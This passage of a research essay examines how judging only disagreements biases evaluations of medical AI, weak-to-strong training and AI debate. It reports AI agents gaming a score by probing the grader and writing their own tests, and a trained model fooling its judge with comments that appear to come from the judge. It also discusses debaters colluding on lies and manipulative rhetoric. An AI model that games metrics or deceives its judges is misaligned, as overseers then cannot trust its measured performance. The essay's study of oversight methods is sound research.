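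The AI's agreement with the pathologists was 0.90 on the random samples, the same as the lowest-scoring pathologist's. On the disputed samples, it was 0.62, higher than one of the three pathologists'. This change in ranking doesn't necessarily mean that the AI is better at hard cases. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a weaker reader can look as good as an expert when the experts disagree.

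They treat an adjudicator's answer as one more expert's opinion. If 60% of experts would give the majority answer on a yes/no case, a new expert matches it 60% of the time and a coin flip matches it 50% of the time. If 95% would give it, the new expert matches it 95% of the time, while the coin flip still matches it 50% of the time. With a 60–40 split, two independently chosen adjudicators would give opposite verdicts 48% of the time.

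The effect appears in chest X-ray readings, where five radiologists supplied the reference labels and three others were the human comparison. When all five agreed on whether an X-ray showed a medical device such as a tube, the human readers had an F1 score of 0.98, and leading AI models scored more than 0.20 lower. When the five split three to two, the human score fell to 0.72, and the models scored about 0.76. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases with high and low expert agreement.

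This could work in favour of an AI when a study judges only disagreements. Such a study counts the AI's clear blunders together with its disputes with an expert over borderline cases. If borderline cases outnumber blunders, the verdicts will tend towards an even split, and readers may conclude that the AI matches the expert.

### What human and AI judges penalize

Human and AI judges can also favour different kinds of answer. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), human experts and an AI judge graded language models' free-text answers to exam questions. Of 743 valid answers, the AI judge accepted 270 and the experts accepted 220. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.649.

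The researchers then picked 74 cases in which one human annotator had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven AI judges, and a senior physician looked for the causes. In three cases, the official answer was out of date. In the others, the annotators tended to reject an answer if it added something unnecessary and wrong, while the AI judges accepted it if it contained the expected information. The annotators also usually rejected invented medical terms, which the AI judges usually accepted. But the annotators accepted valid alternative readings of a question, which the AI judges usually rejected.

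An AI that writes long answers with mistakes in the added material would therefore do better with an AI judge than with a human one. An expert who interprets a question differently from the answer key would do worse with an AI judge. Both tendencies would favour the AI over the expert.

The senior physician saw the official answer, the human annotator's decision and any comments the annotator had left. This suited the study's purpose, because the comments helped to explain the disagreements, but it would be a poor way to decide who was right. A reviewer who reads one side's reasons may adopt them, and one who knows that seven judges voted the same way may defer to the majority.

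### Blinding, independent readings and panels

Defenders of adjudication can reply that better procedures, most obviously blinding, would remove most of these biases. Blinding is easy when both sides produce short entries in the same format, but hard when one side writes like a language model. Doctronic's researchers could have shown the physician only the two diagnoses and the facts of the case, instead of the full notes. That would have made the AI harder to recognize and stopped the length of a note from influencing the verdict.

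Even perfect blinding does not settle how strict the adjudicator should be. *One note in three* (2026) describes an audit of three AI scribes, which draft medical notes from recorded consultations. A panel of AI judges had confirmed some suspected errors and rejected others. A clinician reviewed a mixture of the two without knowing the panel's verdicts and upheld 20 of the 21 confirmed errors. But the clinician also upheld the rejected ones, which the panel had rated as important.

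The AI panel was stricter about what counts as an error, and blinding could not show which standard was right. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that changing only the judge's instructions in this audit raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Investigators therefore need to set the standard before they see how it affects each side.

An adjudicator can also answer the question before seeing either side's answer, as Zhong and colleagues' panel did. Similarly, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians who check an AI judge make their first ratings without seeing its verdicts or one another's. A persuasive explanation then can't influence the first reading, but the adjudicator may miss a detail that one side would have pointed out. Accepting that risk can be worthwhile, because an adjudicator who errs equally often in both directions, and less than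 half of the time, only shrinks the measured lead.

Panels reduce random mistakes much better than they reduce bias. In the earlier example of an equally good AI and expert, the adjudicator wrongly rejected 5% of the AI's correct answers and 35% of the expert's, which gave the AI 65 of 100 disagreements. With a majority vote of three such adjudicators who err independently, these error rates fall to 0.7% and 28.2%, but the AI still wins about 64. If each adjudicator wrongly rejected more than half of the expert's correct answers, a majority vote would reject even more of them.

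A panel with different biases would do better, provided there is a right answer. When experts differ for defensible reasons, Abou Mrad and colleagues advise reporting the range of their judgments instead of a single verdict. Misrai and colleagues want a second independent reviewer, formal adjudication when reviewers disagree, and an "indeterminate" outcome when the record doesn't contain enough information. The physician in Hayat and colleagues' study had such an option, so readers can calculate how much the 17 undecided visits might affect the result.

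*MedEvoEval* (2026) supports the defenders' view that adjudicators can often disagree on individual cases and still agree on who is better. Two physicians independently graded 80 outputs of AI doctors in simulated consultations. They gave the same diagnosis grade, on a five-grade scale, only 71.25% of the time. Yet in 21 of 24 comparisons between groups of outputs, both physicians and an automatic scorer agreed on which group was better. But the comparisons were between AI systems or versions of them, so a general preference for AI or for human doctors could not have affected the result.

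How investigators assign cases to adjudicators can also bias the comparison. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians, a clinical AI called Doctorina and four general-purpose language models. One of four reviewers judged 104 of the 150 cases for the general-purpose models. The same reviewer graded all four models' answers to a given case, so a strict reviewer affected them equally. The answers of the physicians and Doctorina formed a separate block, so a difference in strictness between the blocks could look like a difference in accuracy.

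The most direct check is to give the adjudicator disputes with known answers, such as scans that a later biopsy settled, and measure the error rates e1 and e2 separately. About 60 cases in which the AI was right and 60 in which the expert was right would be enough to estimate error rates of around 20% to within about 10 percentage points. These cases need to be as hard as the real disputes, because an adjudicator who does well on random prostate samples, where pathologists nearly always agree, may do much worse on the disputed ones.

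## Strong models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

People may one day have to supervise AI systems on tasks the systems do better. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small language model in place of the people. They trained much larger models on the small model's labels, including the mistakes, and the larger models usually became more accurate than the small one. They call this weak-to-strong generalization.

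Burns and colleagues scored every model against held-out true labels, so their results don't have the bias from judging only disagreements. The bias would arise if developers trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels for a task without known answers, then asked a third party to judge only the cases where the two models disagree. It could be large, because the strong model learns some of the weaker model's mistakes, and the third party would not see the mistakes both models make.

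### Performance gap recovered

The experiments compare three models. The supervisor is a small model that the researchers fine-tune, or train further, on true labels for part of the data. It then labels the rest. The student is a large model fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels. The ceiling is a copy of the same large model fine-tuned on true labels, which shows roughly how well it can do the task. The researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

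PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1, or 100%, means it matches the ceiling. In one experiment on classifying photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of 41.5%.

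The main experiments used OpenAI's language models on three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | A change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes/no language questions | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | near 0% with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size | training a chain of models, each on labels from the one before |
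| Predicting which chatbot reply a person prefers | about 10%, almost never over 20% | first training the student on the replies without the preferences |

The confidence method had the largest effect. Ordinary fine-tuning penalizes the student whenever it departs from the supervisor's label. The new penalty is a weighted average,

(1 − α) × (distance from the supervisor's label) + α × (distance from the student's own best guess),

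where α rises to 0.75 for the largest students early in training. A student that is sure of its answer then loses less by contradicting the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments on openly available models, tried several methods and found "possible signs" of consistent improvement only with a version of this one.

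The "true" labels in these experiments are the benchmarks' own labels or, in the chatbot task, people's preferences, so they contain some errors. Nahum and colleagues found such errors in PAWS, one of the 22 language tasks. But the labels don't depend on whether the student and supervisor agree, so a mistake that both models make is usually scored as an error for both.

### How much of the supervisor's error the student copies

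In the notation used for an AI and an expert, with the student as the AI and the supervisor as the expert, the two agree on a + d of the cases and the supervisor is right on a + c. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. On yes/no questions, that means d is larger than c, so the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes more often than it makes mistakes where the supervisor was right.

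Students copied their supervisors more as training went on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have given a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" because finding the peak requires the true labels.

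The student also copies more of the supervisor's mistakes when they are more predictable. When the supervisor's errors were random, the student couldn't learn them and became much more accurate than its training labels. A student that could reproduce the supervisor exactly improved very little. In the most extreme test, the supervisor's answer was added to the text of every question. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence method.

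Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so a very capable one may predict people's mistakes far better than these students predicted a small model's.

### What research since 2023 has changed

Several theoretical papers have since examined which errors pass from supervisor to student. In the simplified statistical setting of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student inherits the supervisor's error in full in the patterns it learns, but it can still beat the supervisor because it filters out noise in the patterns it doesn't learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) applies similar reasoning to choosing a supervisor. The most accurate supervisor may not be the best one for a given student, because that depends on which errors the student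 would inherit. Developers need some true labels to find out which supervisor is best.

More labels from the supervisor can also hurt the student's performance. Burns and colleagues expected that ordinary fine-tuning on unlimited labels would make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that a moderate number of labels works best, and cites large experiments on language models in which adding more eventually eliminated the gain. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors that rely on misleading cues and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This helps in some conditions, but the student can also be confident about mistakes it has copied.

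Goel and colleagues provide the numbers needed to estimate how many errors the two models share. They trained 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 yes/no tasks, using the confidence method. On average, the supervisor was right 79.2% of the time, the trained student 82.5% and the ceiling 86.3%, which gives a PGR of about 46%. The student gained more on tasks where its errors were initially less like the supervisor's. Goel and colleagues excluded three weaker supervisors from these averages because these supervisors made the student worse on some tasks.

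Goel and colleagues also report the student's average accuracy on questions that only the supervisor, only the ceiling, both or neither answered correctly. These averages imply that the student and supervisor were both wrong on roughly 12% of questions, compared with under 4% if their errors had been independent. They also imply that the supervisor was wrong on about 70% of the questions the student got wrong.

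Copying probably explains only a minority of these shared errors. The ceiling model, which never saw the supervisor's labels, was also wrong on about 9.5 of the 12 points. Many of those questions were presumably too hard for all three models, and some may have had wrong labels.

The largest reported gain comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which gave the problem to AI agents. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning existing methods to predict which chat replies people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing and testing their own methods, and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic, where the researchers work, the agents' work cost about $18,000.

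The results were less consistent elsewhere. When Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, one worked on both mathematics and code, and the other only on mathematics. They applied a third method to the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem. They had no access to the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score. Some changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to learn which answer was right. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. Wen and colleagues could detect these tricks and test the methods on fresh data because they had true labels.

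### If a third party judges only the disagreements

Some studies in this field already have a third party judge the models. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), GPT-4 compared models trained on a weak language model's feedback with models trained on human feedback. Such comparisons don't show what share of the gap a model has recovered.

Suppose developers want to calculate a PGR anyway, and that on a set of yes/no questions the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling 95%. The student and supervisor are both wrong on 12% of questions, so only the student is right on 18% and only the supervisor on 8%. The true PGR is (80 − 70)/(95 − 70), or 40%.

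The developers don't know the answers, so they treat every answer the models agree on as correct and send the other 26% of questions to an adjudicator who makes no mistakes. This adds 12 points to each model's score.

| | True labels | Revised labels, ceiling kept at 95% | Revised labels for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 70% | 82% | 82% |
| Student | 80% | 92% | 92% |
| Ceiling | 95% | 95% | 85.4% |
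| PGR | 40% | 77% | 294% |

The student's lead over the supervisor is 10 points in every column. The PGR changes because it divides that lead by the distance between supervisor and ceiling, which the shared errors have reduced from 25 points to 13. As a result, the student appears to have recovered most of the gap, although it has recovered less than half.

The last column shows what happens if the developers also score the ceiling model on the revised labels, which are wrong for the 12% of questions that the other two both got wrong. Suppose the ceiling model is right on 90% of these. It then loses 10.8 points for correct answers that don't match the labels and gains 1.2 points for wrong answers that do, so its score falls from 95% to 85.4%. The student now appears to beat the ceiling model, which is meant to show how well the student could do with perfect labels.

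With C for the ceiling's true accuracy, S for the student's, and q for the share of the shared errors that the ceiling gets right, this reversal happens whenever

q > (C − S)/(2d).

In the example, q has to exceed 62.5%. The threshold is much lower when the student is already close to the ceiling. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the threshold would have been about 15%, and the ceiling was right on roughly 23% of the shared errors. If they had judged only the disagreements, the student would have scored about 95% and the ceiling about 93%, although the ceiling was actually almost four points better.

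However, a PGR above 100% doesn't prove that the labels are biased, because a supervisor knows some things that the ceiling model doesn't, and the student can learn from both. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, a model that was right whenever the supervisor or the ceiling model was right would have scored 89.2%, about three points above the ceiling model.

Developers without true labels would also have trouble finding a ceiling, because the ceiling model is trained on true labels. They could use a figure from a similar task, as in the middle column, or train a model on the revised labels, though a model trained that way would learn some of the shared errors.

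A worse student could get a higher PGR by copying its supervisor, just as an AI could raise its score by copying the expert. Suppose another student copies the supervisor on 94% of the questions and correctly overrules it on the other 6%. It is right 76% of the time, so its true PGR is 24%. On the revised labels, the supervisor scores 94% and the student 100%, so with the ceiling kept at 95%, the PGR is 600%. Wen and colleagues' AI agents searched for the highest PGR on true labels. Agents that did the same on the revised labels would be rewarded for making the student copy its supervisor.

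As with an AI and an expert, shared errors don't affect the student's lead over its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a related result, which ties the student's gain to its "misfit", the difference between its predictions and the supervisor's labels:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε).

When the questions are yes/no, the models disagree on b + c of them, and the student's gain in accuracy is exactly b − c, which equals (b + c) − 2c. In the example, that is 26 − 16, or 10 points. To express this gain as a share of the gap, developers also need to know how many errors the models have in common.

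### Tasks with answers that people can check later

In the example, about 16 of every 100 agreed answers are wrong. Random checks of the agreed cases would reveal these shared errors if the adjudicator could recognize them. But weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks that people can't judge well, so an adjudicator may approve many of the wrong answers, especially if they are mistakes people tend to make.

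Developers can instead test the method on tasks where the supervisors don't know the answer but a record of it exists. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses guessing an author's gender from a piece of writing. People were right only 60% of the time on the test questions, and language models did much better. The researchers could establish this because they knew who had written each piece. An adjudicator with no more information than the human labellers could not have shown it.

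Investigators can score a model's forecasts of elections or A/B tests once the results are known, including those on which the student and supervisor agreed. This removes the need for an adjudicator, but the results can take years, and some questions never get an answer. A method that works on forecasts for next month may also fail on questions about the next decade.

Other answers are quick to check, such as the result of a calculation or whether a program passes its tests. Developers have to keep these checks out of training. On the coding task, Wen and colleagues' agents wrote and ran their own tests to get the labels, bypassing both the supervisor and the student. On the mathematics task, the agents found that the most common answer to a problem was often right. A high PGR obtained this way is no evidence of how the student would do on a task with no tests to run.

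Even correct answers can give a misleading picture of a model's ability. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models with few examples, unreliable rewards, or rewards that the models generated themselves. Some models quickly reached high rewards on the training questions by giving correct answers that their written reasoning didn't support. They had memorized answers and did poorly on new questions. Training them on worked reasoning before the weak supervision recovered much of the lost performance, so the result depended largely on what a model had already learned.

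Developers might also measure shared errors on a checkable task and use that figure to correct results on an uncheckable one. Goel and colleagues' results suggest this would be unreliable because the similarity between two models' errors depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task. A figure measured on arithmetic could be far too low for legal questions, even with the same student and supervisor.

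Another option is to train the student on easy questions, for which people can supply true labels, and hope that it does well on hard ones. When Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, the students improved on the average puzzle, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this approach under harder conditions, along with methods that use no labels. No method was reliable. When the prompt asked whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. On mathematics problems, a note that someone agreed with one of two solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points, although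 the note was unrelated to which solution was right.

Canavan and colleagues also tested how well the methods recognized malicious computer commands after training on examples that were almost all safe. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, only one method exceeded 0.75. It had learned from a separate set of easy labelled statements, and it scored 0.87 with a large model but 0.67 with a smaller one. The researchers didn't test weak-to-strong training itself, so it may do better or worse.

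If a supervisor and a student both labelled political statements by their leaning, they would share many errors. Canavan and colleagues found these failures using true test labels, which they note "would not be available for real tasks that are beyond human capability". They worry most about uses such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, where a method could fail for a long time before anyone found out.

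## Debates between AI systems judged by people or weaker models

To supervise a model on questions they can't answer themselves, developers could have a second model argue against its answers. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue with each other before a human judge who knows less than they do. The judge resolves disagreements, as an adjudicator does, so the measured accuracy of a debate can be biased in the same way if the judge sees only the answers that the systems dispute.

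### The rules of the game

Both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks as the winner whichever gave the most useful true information. In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on vacation. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only that last point rather than everything about both places.

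The same trick can settle questions too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose one system states how many prime numbers there are below some huge number, and how many are in each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. The opponent picks that half, the first system splits it again, and so on until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect players and a reliable judge, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in many board games.

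People are not reliable judges in this sense, so the proposal depends on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The original experiment tested this with handwritten digits. Two programs had access to the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge, a simple image classifier, received only six pixels, which the two programs chose in turn. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random.

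### Experiments that assign the answers

The rules allow both systems to give the same answer, but most experiments don't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and each debater had to defend the answer it was given. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked the genuine quotations.

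| Judge | Answering alone | One AI arguing for one answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The middle column shows a baseline called consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. More persuasive AIs made the judge more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy.

Much of this gain may have come from the quotations, which gave the judge facts it lacked. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested nine tasks with 128 questions each, including mathematics and logic problems that the judge could read in full. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

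The largest recent test with people also gave mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main debate experiment, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. It did not rise after consultancy. Accuracy started low partly because the researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges held a false belief about the topic. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and for a group that size 57.6% is not clearly better than chance.

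Model judges mostly did not improve. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Verification bias affects none of these figures, because every question was in dispute and the researchers knew the right answers and checked every verdict. Other experiments have the same design. The debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also had to defend assigned answers, and the models in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had to argue for the right answer exactly half the time.

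However, because of this design, a judge accuracy of 88% applies only to disputes in which exactly one side is right. It doesn't cover disputes in which both sides are wrong, or answers and statements within a debate that both sides accept.

### From judge accuracy to the accuracy of the answers

Suppose an organization has an AI and an expert each answer the 1,000 questions in the earlier example and holds a debate wherever their answers differ. They give the same answer to 850 questions, and 799 of those answers are right. A judge settles the other 150 and is right 80% of the time, which adds 120 right answers.

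If the organization treats the undisputed answers as right, it reports an accuracy of (850 + 120)/1,000, or 97.0%. The true accuracy is (799 + 120)/1,000, or 91.9%. The next table repeats the calculation for other judges.

| Judge's accuracy on disputes | Reported accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | 93.6% | 88.5% |
| 60% | 94.0% | 88.9% |
| 80% | 97.0% | 91.9% |
| 88% | 98.2% | 93.1% |
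| 100% | 100% | 94.9% |

The reported accuracy is always 5.1 points too high, because 5.1% of the questions are shared errors. With a perfect judge, the organization would report that it never makes a mistake. The AI alone is right in 60% of the disputes, which makes it right on 88.9% of all the questions. A judge who is right in less than 60% of the disputes, as the people in Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment were on their questions, makes the final answers less accurate than the AI's own. The reported figure is still well above 90% in that case.

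If the questions have more than two possible answers, both sides can be wrong. If this happens in 30 of the 150 disputes, a judge who has to pick one side and is right 80% of the time in the usual experiments gets only 96 of the 150 right, and true accuracy falls to 89.5%.

### When the critic is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the debaters agree, so their results show how many errors go undisputed. One copy of a model, the proposer, wrote a program or answered a visual puzzle. Another copy, the critic, decided whether to accept the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. Every problem had tests or an answer key, so the researchers could also score the answers the critic accepted.

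The first three columns of figures below come from their counts. The last column shows how accurate the proposer would have appeared if a perfect judge had settled the disputes and nobody had checked the rest.

| Model and task | Critic accepted | Accepted but wrong | Proposer's true accuracy | Accuracy if only disputes are judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 70.0% | 8.3% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
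| Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles | 79.0% | 20.2% | 60.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, programs | 77.4% | 7.2% | 73.7% | 80.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B, programs | 82.0% | 17.3% | 67.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programs | 67.5% | 13.0% | 65.2% | 78.2% |

Judging only the disputes would have reversed two rankings. Gemini solved slightly more puzzles than Opus, but Opus would have appeared ten points ahead because its critic missed more of its errors. Qwen3.5-122B wrote more correct programs than gpt-oss, but would have appeared to write fewer. Two copies of one model probably share more errors than an AI and a person would, so these figures are closer to a bad case than a typical one.

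The judge in this study also saw the accepted answers, but it doesn't seem to have caught many of the errors. After full debates, it approved wrong answers on 8.3% of Gemini's puzzles and 18.5% of Opus's, nearly the same shares as the critic. When two debaters agree, a weak judge may accept their answer without checking it. Elasky and colleagues found that the judge paired with gpt-oss tended to do this. Among the verdicts it got right, it had done its own checking in 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate. Auditors of undisputed answers should therefore probably not be told that both sides agreed.

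Debate still improved the judge's verdicts for three of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than the rebuttals.

### Whether a debater would expose a shared error

A defender of debate can reply that these critics had no reason to look hard for errors. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, a system is rewarded for winning. If both systems start with the same wrong answer, either can win by switching to the right one and pointing out the other's mistake, so training should remove shared errors.

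This works only if a debate takes place. If an organization holds debates only when the first answers differ, neither system has a chance to challenge an agreed answer.

The system must also suspect the error and expect the judge to believe it. Suppose that each system wins half of the time if neither challenges their shared answer. A challenge wins with probability h if the shared answer is wrong and f if it is right. A system that thinks the answer is wrong with probability q gains by challenging it if

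qh + (1 − q)f > 1/2.

With a good judge, for whom h is 80% and f is 20%, a challenge is worthwhile when the system gives the answer more than a 50% chance of being wrong. If the judge also tends to believe the wrong answer, so that h is only 60% and f is still 20%, that probability must exceed 75%. If h is below 50% and f is lower still, a challenge is never worthwhile, even at 100%. Debate is therefore least likely to reveal errors that the systems share and people also believe. Irving and colleagues raised this worry, since people tend to judge arguments by whether they already accept the conclusion.

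If an error comes from information that both systems lack, the debate won't reveal it, however the systems are rewarded. Two copies of one model, or two models trained on much the same text, will often lack the same information.

The reward also has to keep the systems in competition. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both systems when both seem honest, but warned that the systems could then collude on consistent lies. They also described how training could fail even with the right reward. Once both systems have become honest, they may lose the ability to detect lies, and one can then go back to lying and win for a while.

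Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the effect of such a reward on mathematics problems. They trained one model to play both proposer and critic, with a weaker model as judge. The proposer's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that it won, and the critic's reward was the remaining share, so the critic received almost nothing when it conceded. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions.

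This supports the defenders in one respect, since a trained critic leaves few answers undisputed. But the critic also objects to correct answers, so a dispute is no longer a sign that something is wrong, and the result depends almost entirely on the judge. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. More importantly, later in training, the proposer without a critic learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge, and its accuracy fell, while accuracy with a critic held up.

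In preliminary runs, allowing draws or using a critic that did not train alongside the proposer worked no better than having no critic, which fits the argument that the critic needs a reason to attack. But the researchers scored everything against known answers, and the experiment doesn't show how a critic would do on questions where the judge shares the proposer's mistake.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models don't compete but work through their differences step by step towards a consensus, which the judge then reviews. For one pair of models, this method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. The method may help weak judges follow the argument, but it gives neither model an incentive to challenge a wrong consensus.

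### What sways the judges

Even if every error is disputed, the judge's mistakes favour one side, rather than just adding noise, unless the judge wrongly rejects the AI's correct answers (e1) about as often as the expert's (e2).

Judges' overall accuracy doesn't show whether the two error rates are equal. The people who judged debates in Khan and colleagues' experiment were wrong 12% of the time, but copies of one model argued both sides, so we can't tell from this figure whether judges favor an AI over an expert. If both error rates were 12%, a true lead of 3.0 points would be measured as 2.3. At the 57.6% accuracy that Carro and colleagues found, it would be measured as less than half a point, and an investigator would need a very large number of disputes to detect it.

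Deference to the AI is a clearer case of bias. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues in which people who could question a language model did better than people alone or the model alone. On factual questions, people sent fewer messages in conversations that led to right answers than in those that led to wrong ones (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and they did best when they asked the model nothing. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy raises scores without anyone catching the model's mistakes.

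They then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered hard questions with the help of a language model that was right 75% of the time on its own. The people were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they had also read short arguments for both answers. In the second, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and an invented language called Lojban. They saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got research suggestions from GPT-4, which did not help overall. The two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time, about as often as if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

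After their research, the participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. If a judge in a debate knows which answer is the AI's and leans towards it like this, e2 will be higher than e1. A judge who always sided with the AI would award it all 150 disputes in the 1,000-case example, and its reported accuracy would be 100%. The main experiment did not include a debate, though, and an expert arguing the other side might have supplied the contrary evidence that the participants didn't find.

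Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can sway people even when they hear both sides. In their preregistered study, 369 people each read one of 68 AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In 64 of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as padding, needless jargon or logical fallacies. This side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. The manipulation shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

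If only the AI argues this way, the judge's error rates become unequal. Suppose a judge who is otherwise right 80% of the time shifts by 8.6 points towards the AI. Then e1 falls to 11.4% and e2 rises to 28.6%, and an AI that is no better than the expert would win 58.6% of the disputes. With 150 disputes in 1,000 cases, this would give the AI a false lead of 2.6 points. If both sides are equally likely to use such rhetoric, it adds only noise.

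The effect may be smaller with ordinary arguments, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. It may be larger with systems trained to persuade. None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect by itself. Only 30% of the participants correctly identified the manipulating side. They chose that side less often than the other participants did (48% against 63%), so warning judges what to look for might help.

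Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the AI always spoke first, these figures would make e1 37% and e2 59%, and an AI no better than the expert would win 61% of the disputes. Randomizing the order would turn this bias into noise. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier to judge.

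A judge's existing beliefs can also favour one side. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. After the debate, the model chose the right answer 93% of the time with the true belief and 8% of the time with the false one. Human judges change their minds more easily, but one who learned from the same textbooks as the expert may reject an AI that correctly contradicts those textbooks, which raises e1. If the judge's false beliefs are as likely to match the AI's answer as the expert's, they only add noise. Several judges who vote independently can reduce that noise. In the same study, confidence-weighted votes by groups of people were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, and letting people discuss the case first did not make them more accurate.

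A judge's error rates can also change as the debaters learn. In early runs of the 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of the critic's arguments. The critic began to write longer arguments and soon won on almost every problem, so the judge was rejecting many correct solutions. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this, but it also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Developers who measure a judge's error rates before training would have to measure them again afterwards.
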